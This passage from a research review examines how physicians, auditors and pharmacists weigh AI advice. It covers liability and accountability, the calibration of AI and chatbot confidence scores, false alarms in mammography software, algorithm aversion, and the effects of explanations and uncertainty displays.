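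Broader surveys show that many physicians expect to be held responsible, but not which error they think would bring more blame. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four surveys about accountability for an AI's misdiagnosis. The share of respondents who raised this concern ranged from 12% to 85% across the surveys, with a combined estimate of 38% (95% confidence interval 9% to 73%). Because the results varied so much, the combined estimate is a poor guide to the views of any particular group of physicians.

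Physicians may currently be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow wrong AI advice, and for disregarding available information if they reject correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that courts judge negligence against customary practice, and that the use of AI is still too uneven to have become customary. If AI becomes common enough to be part of standard care, ignoring its advice will be harder to defend.

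The same review cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has also received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. Sokol recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, and that they give a reason other than the advice itself. Physicians who expected to do this would have to justify following the AI as well as overruling it.

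### Accountability in auditing and financial reporting

Auditors may have more reason than physicians to fear blame for using AI. In another mock-jury experiment, *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, jurors were more likely to find auditors negligent when an AI had performed an audit procedure than when human auditors had. The difference was larger for complex tasks and seemed to arise because jurors trusted the AI-based approach less.

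This experiment is evidence that jurors sometimes punish reliance on a machine, which could help explain why auditors required smaller adjustments when the evidence against a client came from an AI. But the AI in this experiment did the work instead of people, whereas the radiologists read the scans themselves and got a second opinion from the AI. The experiment also didn't compare an auditor who followed an AI with one who overruled it. An auditor who ignored her firm's AI and then missed a misstatement might fare as badly as the radiologist who ignored a correct flag.

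In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) tested whether accountability changes how people use advice by varying how much participants expected to have to justify their decisions. They asked 410 online workers to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the estimate for an operating decision, a choice about what to do with an asset, in this case whether to sell. Others had to report the value on a business loan application, where a lender might question it.

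After giving a first estimate, participants received one from either an algorithm called eValEstate or a human estate agent called Val Jones. The advice was always 6% below their own figure. Some participants also read that 90% of the adviser's estimates fell within $5,000 of the actual sale price. The table shows the average weight of advice.

| Decision and adviser | No accuracy rate | Accuracy rate of 90% |
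|---|---|---|
| Whether to sell, algorithm | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Loan application, algorithm | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Loan application, human | 0.58 | 0.79 |

When participants were given no accuracy rate, they gave the algorithm clearly more weight on the loan application (0.72) than when deciding whether to sell (0.53), the opposite of what would be expected if accountability made people discount machines. Aghazadeh and colleagues think people expect others to see an algorithm as objective, which makes its estimate easier to defend. In a supplementary experiment, participants told to aim for objectivity preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than those told to aim for accuracy.

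On the loan application, disclosing the accuracy rate raised the weight on the human's advice from 0.58 to 0.79 but did not raise the weight on the algorithm's. The researchers' explanation is that people who expect scrutiny examine information more critically and notice that an algorithm with 90% accuracy is wrong 10% of the time. So accountability may remove the benefit of publishing an algorithm's accuracy without making people distrust the algorithm overall.

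The experiment is a weak test of how professionals behave, because the participants earned $1 each and no lender would read their applications. Those who filled in the application reported only slightly more pressure to justify their use of the advice (3.82 out of 7, against 3.44). The advice was also always below the participants' own estimates, which may have made it more attractive because a low valuation is easier to defend to a lender than a high one.

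Research on auditors supports the accountability explanation more strongly. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people working on financial reports generally gave an algorithm's advice less weight than a human's, especially when the risk of inspection was high. An auditor who expects a regulator to examine her files may find a specialist's reasoning easier to document than an AI's, and so discount the AI even if she thinks it is accurate.

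Company executives also have to defend their accounts, but they don't always discount AI. The Wisconsin School of Business's *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) describes an experiment by Emily Griffith, Cassandra Estep and Nikki MacKenzie with 115 financial executives, 62% of whom were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. The executives valued an imaginary company's patent after seeing their auditor's estimate. The researchers varied whether the estimate came from a human auditor or the audit firm's AI, and whether the executive's own company used human specialists or AI for its financial reporting.

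Executives whose imaginary company used AI moved the valuation nearly 20% closer to the auditor's estimate when an AI had produced it, a difference of about $1.05 million. When the company used only human specialists, executives considered the AI's estimate almost as reasonable as a human auditor's. The experiment did not vary accountability, so it can't measure its effect. But holding a job with legal and financial responsibility evidently doesn't make people discount AI in every setting. An executive whose own company relies on AI may find it awkward to reject an auditor's estimate because an AI produced it.

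### Two checks in the CheXpert experiment

One indirect test of accountability among medical professionals comes from the CheXpert experiment, in which Agarwal and colleagues offered randomly chosen radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy. The closer a radiologist's probabilities were to the specialists' verdicts, the better her chance of winning it. The bonus did not significantly change how the AI affected their work, so it seems unlikely that they used the AI badly just because they had no reason to try. But a malpractice lawsuit, unlike the bonus, punishes particular kinds of error, and defending against one costs far more than $120.

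The other check was for the one-sided caution that fear of missing a finding might produce. A cautious radiologist might raise her estimate when the AI's probability is higher than hers but refuse to lower it when the AI's is lower. In the simplest version, she reports the larger of the two probabilities. If she thinks the chance of a finding is 30%, she stays at 30% when the AI gives 5% but moves to 60% when the AI gives 60%.

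When CheXpert was confident that a finding was absent, the radiologists lowered their estimates on average and became more accurate. They would not have lowered them if they had reported the larger of their own probability and the AI's. A model in which they underweighted the AI and ignored the overlap between its reading and their own also fitted the data better than that rule.

Radiologists may still have been cautious in a milder way, lowering their estimates after a reassuring AI result by less than they raised them after an equally strong warning. Showing that they sometimes lower their estimates doesn't rule this out. They might also have reported honest probabilities and let fear affect only their decisions, for instance by agreeing with the AI that the chance of disease is 5% but ordering another scan anyway.

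The radiologists also knew that they were reading old cases for a study, so no patient could sue them. Their behaviour shows that professionals underweight AI even when they face no liability, but not how much liability affects radiologists in a hospital, where a missed finding can lead to a lawsuit. Habits from clinical practice might have carried over into the experiment, but a habit of never lowering an estimate would have shown up in the data.

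## What professionals can tell about the AI's reliability

The radiologists in the CheXpert experiment faced no risk of a lawsuit, but they still had to judge which of the AI's probabilities to trust. An AI's right and wrong answers often look alike. A physician who can't tell them apart has to give them all the same weight, and so gives the right ones too little.

Suppose an AI judges 100 cases. It reports 90% confidence in 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confidence in the other 50, of which 30 are right. A physician working alone is right 70% of the time in both groups. If she follows the AI in the first group and her own judgment in the second, she gets 45 + 35 = 80 cases right. Now suppose the AI gives the same answers but reports 90% confidence in all of them. She can no longer tell the two groups apart. If she has to rely on one source throughout, her best option is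 to follow the AI, which gets 75 right.

With experience, she would learn that the answers the AI marks "90%" are right 75% of the time, and she would discount them. This discount is correct overall, but it also applies to the 50 answers for which 90% was accurate. An observer who looked only at those 50 would conclude that she underweights the AI, even though she used everything she knew.

Dermatologists in Germany had great difficulty telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 of them to classify 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and it was right, and in 82 of the 569 cases (14%)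 where they were right and it was wrong. On a separate measure, they relied slightly more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but the AI raised their accuracy by only one percentage point.

### How a miscalibrated score misleads

An AI's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone choose which answers to accept. This happens if the AI is right 75% of the time and reports 75% confidence in every answer. But poorly calibrated confidence can be informative. If an AI's "90%" answers are right 70% of the time and its "60%" answers are right 40% of the time, a physician who knows this can subtract 20 points from the stated confidence.

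A physician who doesn't know about the AI's miscalibration can reason perfectly and still reach a wrong estimate. Suppose she knows a fact about the patient that isn't in the AI's data and has a likelihood ratio of 1/3, so she divides the AI's odds by three. The table shows her resulting estimate when the AI is overconfident and when it is underconfident.

| | AI's probability | Share of such patients who have the disease | Her estimate | Right estimate |
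|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident AI | 90% | 60% | 75% | 33% |
| Underconfident AI | 60% | 90% | 33% | 75% |

If her threshold for treatment is 50%, the overconfident AI leads her to treat a patient she should have left untreated, and the underconfident AI leads her to overrule a recommendation to treat that she should have followed.

### The stated confidence of language models

A physician can ask a chatbot how confident it is in an answer. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested whether these confidence ratings are accurate. They gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions at the level of a medical degree, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100 after every answer.

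They measured the mismatch as expected calibration error. To calculate it, a researcher groups the answers by stated confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. If a model's stated confidence is 95% on half its answers and 85% of those are correct, and its stated confidence is 70% on the other half and 70% of those are correct, its error is 5 percentage points.

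| Model | Answers right | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact figures are dated. But the table shows that a more accurate model isn't always better calibrated, since Gemini 2.5 came second on accuracy and fifth on calibration. Calibration also varied by subject, with an average error of 4.1 points on skin questions and 14.1 on social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. A physician who learned to trust a chatbot's confidence on rashes could easily trust it too much on vaccination policy.

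A model that claimed 90% confidence every time and was always right would have a calibration error of 10 points, so Boie and colleagues are wrong to write that an error of that size means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. A low error also doesn't show that physicians can use the model's confidence to pick out wrong answers. GPT-5 could have reduced its error to zero by claiming 91.1% confidence, its overall accuracy, on every question.

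On harder questions, where a physician most needs to know whether to trust the answer, an AI's confidence may not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tried several ways to improve the stated confidence of two small models that answer questions about medical images. With every method, the models' confidence distinguished right from wrong answers no better than chance on questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning. Both models were much smaller than the leading chatbots, which may do better.

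Other measures of confidence have problems too. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* used the probability a model internally assigns to its chosen answer. This was better calibrated than stated confidence in every model, but only slightly so for GPT-4o. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured how consistently models gave the same answer to the same question. By this measure, even the best models in the study, including OpenAI's o1, were overconfident. A physician who asks a chatbot twice and gets the same diagnosis therefore has little more reason to trust it.

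Radiologists face a further difficulty because a score's meaning depends on the program that produced it. *Making AI severity scores more reliable in radiology* warns that a score of 3 can have different implications in different vendors' programs, or in the same program after an update. A radiologist who has learned from experience how to interpret a 3 may therefore misinterpret it after an update.

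### False alarms

Many programs give an alarm rather than a probability, and most alarms for a rare disease are false, as in the earlier example of cancer screening. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a program flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. It flags 9 of the 10 ill patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, are right.

A radiologist who dismissed every alarm would be right 99 times out of 108, which could easily convince her that the alarms are worthless. But she would miss all nine ill patients the program had found. Following every alarm would mean recalling 99 healthy patients, so it is better than dismissing them all if missing a case is more than 11 times as bad as a needless recall. She could do better than either by examining each flagged area closely, but she may not look hard if she expects a false alarm.

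With fewer false alarms, each alarm is more likely to be right. If the program cleared 99% of healthy patients, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and nearly half of all its alarms would be right.

Older mammography programs raised many false alarms. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports that by 2010 American radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious areas on a scan, for about 74% of mammograms. The programs alone found more cancers than radiologists did in test sets, but large studies of actual screening found no significant improvement in accuracy. According to the review, this was probably because the programs made one or two false marks per case. A later AI program found 80% of cancers of a type that radiologists often miss, but it still made 3.9 false marks per mammogram, according to *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence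 System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma*.

Radiologists may have followed too many of the marks, so none of this proves that they learned to ignore them. *Reduction of False-Positive Markings on Mammograms* found CAD marks in 83% of the cases where radiologists had recalled women unnecessarily. This isn't strong evidence that the marks caused the recalls, because a program that makes one or two false marks per case will mark most mammograms anyway.

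*How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022) tested whether radiologists can work out what it means when a program flags a mammogram. The researchers told 28 radiologists how common breast cancer was in a group of women, how often the program flagged women with cancer, how often it flagged women without it, and whether it had flagged a particular mammogram. The radiologists had to estimate the chance of cancer from these facts alone, without seeing the mammogram.

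The radiologists overestimated the chance of cancer by 30 percentage points on average. Their estimates were too high whether or not the program had flagged the mammogram, and the frequency of cancer had no detectable effect on their answers. They even gave some chance of cancer when it was impossible because the program caught every cancer and had not flagged the mammogram.

Part of the overestimate may be an artefact of the experiment. The right answer was below 10% in 36 of the 40 combinations of figures that the researchers used, so a radiologist who guessed could be far too high but hardly too low. Still, people who overestimate the chance of cancer after an alarm are not dismissing alarms. These radiologists had only read about false alarms. In a clinic they would have to check them one after another, and the experiment can't show how that would change their behaviour. It does show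 that displaying a program's error rates isn't enough. The researchers suggest that the program should also display the resulting probability of cancer, so that radiologists don't have to calculate it.

### After people see an algorithm make mistakes

Professionals also judge an AI by the mistakes they have seen it make. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how people react to such mistakes in five experiments with about 2,400 laboratory participants and online workers. Participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done in three of the experiments, and estimated how US states ranked by number of airline passengers in the other two.

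A statistical model forecast the same outcomes. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. In four of the experiments, the researchers varied whether participants saw the model's earlier results, the person's, both or neither before choosing.

The model was always the better choice. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predictions about business students and almost twice as large in predictions about airline passengers. But in all four experiments, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Seeing a person's larger errors did not make participants significantly less willing to choose the person. Even participants who had seen the model outperform the person chose it less often than those who had never seen its results, although in one experiment this difference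 could be due to chance.

Participants were reasonable to lose some confidence in the model. In the first experiment, it forecast where students ranked in their class on a scale of 1 to 100 and was off by about 23 points on average, and participants may have expected better. Their mistake was to prefer a person whose forecasts were off by about 27. After seeing the model's results, participants rated their confidence in the model and in the person about equally, but most still chose the person.

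Research summarised in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) supports the idea that inflated expectations are partly responsible. It also suggests that people doubt an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. If inflated expectations do play a part, telling professionals in advance how often an AI is wrong might soften their reaction to its first error.

Another remedy is to let people adjust the algorithm's answer. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. This remedy is less promising for physicians and auditors, who can usually change the AI's answer as much as they like and still underweight it.

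The experiments with business students and airline passengers didn't test professionals, and the evidence on physicians is mixed. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on an algorithm and did worse as a result. But the radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham followed gradually rejected fewer of their program's positive results, although they had probably seen it make mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, which would leave them trusting it too much. Its participants probably assumed someone had already validated the AI, so they may have had more faith in it than people had in an unfamiliar forecasting model.

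### Explanations

An explanation might help a professional judge an AI's answer by giving her something to check. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a test of this by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues. They gave each of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

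The design was split evenly between two kinds of explanation, and each physician saw only one. Local explanations put a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Global explanations showed a similar X-ray from an earlier patient with the same diagnosis.

| | Box on the X-ray | Similar earlier X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
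| Physicians' accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped physicians use correct advice but had no clear effect on accuracy when the advice was wrong. Physicians accepted most of the wrong advice with either kind of explanation. They also agreed with the AI more quickly when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was right. A box therefore seems to make advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot.

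With six of the eight suggestions right, physicians were still more accurate overall with the boxes (about 75.5%) than with the similar X-rays (70.5%). If the four percentages in the table held in general, boxes would be the better choice for any AI that was right more than a quarter of the time. But a physician who accepted every suggestion would have scored 75%, so even with the boxes, physicians were barely more accurate than the AI alone. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

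The AI also displayed a confidence level, which the researchers chose at random between 65% and 94%. The level was therefore unrelated to whether the advice was right, but the physicians had no way of knowing this.

Some explanations do seem to help radiologists be selective. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without lesions, was 83.8% with an AI that explained its answers and 79.1% with one that did not. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the gain apparently came from fewer false alarms.

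Radiologists can check different parts of an AI's answer depending on what its explanation covers. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* interviewed users of an AI that works out how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions but not how the AI got from the lesions to the stage. Greater trust is also a poor measure of an explanation's success. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* found that explanations increased trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging, but this doesn't show whether physicians trusted the right answers. Nor do we know whether auditors were right to rely more on an AI's evidence when it came with detailed explanations.

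### Showing uncertainty, feedback and training

If the AI's confidence is informative, the obvious remedy is to display it. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 pharmacists, who compared photographs of pills in a bottle with a reference image and accepted or rejected the bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI. Half the pharmacists saw only the AI's verdict on whether the pills matched, while the other half also saw a chart of the probabilities behind it.

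The researchers chose the bottles so that 24 in every 100 contained the wrong pills and the AI gave wrong advice on 18. The table shows how often pharmacists made the correct decision.

| Bottle and advice (number of bottles) | No AI | AI verdict only | AI verdict and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right pills, AI advises accepting (60) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pills, AI advises rejecting (22) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
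| Right pills, AI advises rejecting (16) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pills, AI advises accepting (2) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Across all rows, the chart reduced the share of wrong advice that pharmacists accepted from about 19% to 14%, but raised the share of right advice that they rejected from about 3% to 5%. Most of the advice was right, so overall accuracy was slightly lower with the chart (93.1%) than without it (94.2%).

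The chart may still have been an improvement, since giving a patient the wrong pills is worse than checking a bottle again. Per 100 bottles, pharmacists with the chart accepted about one fewer bottle of wrong pills and rejected about two more bottles of correct ones. Some of the differences are very uncertain. Only two bottles had wrong pills that the AI advised accepting, so the gap between 76.7% and 83.3% is a difference of two decisions, with 30 decisions in each group.

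The pharmacists became more cautious about accepting a bottle, but that doesn't mean they became better at judging the advice. However, reliability cues beside ChatGPT's recommendations, including traffic-light ratings, raised physicians' overall scores.

Training and feedback also have a mixed record. The 20-hour course that physicians in Pakistan took before using ChatGPT did not prevent flawed advice from lowering their scores. AuntMinnieEurope's *Short-term feedback fails to increase chest CAD effectiveness* (2012) describes a study in which Dutch researchers told readers of chest X-rays how well they had done after using a CAD program. The readers became no better at telling the program's true marks from its false ones. Brief feedback would probably teach even less in ordinary screening, where true alarms are rare. In the example of 1,000 patients, one alarm in 12 is right, so a radiologist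 who learned the outcome of 20 alarms would have about an 18% chance of seeing only false ones.
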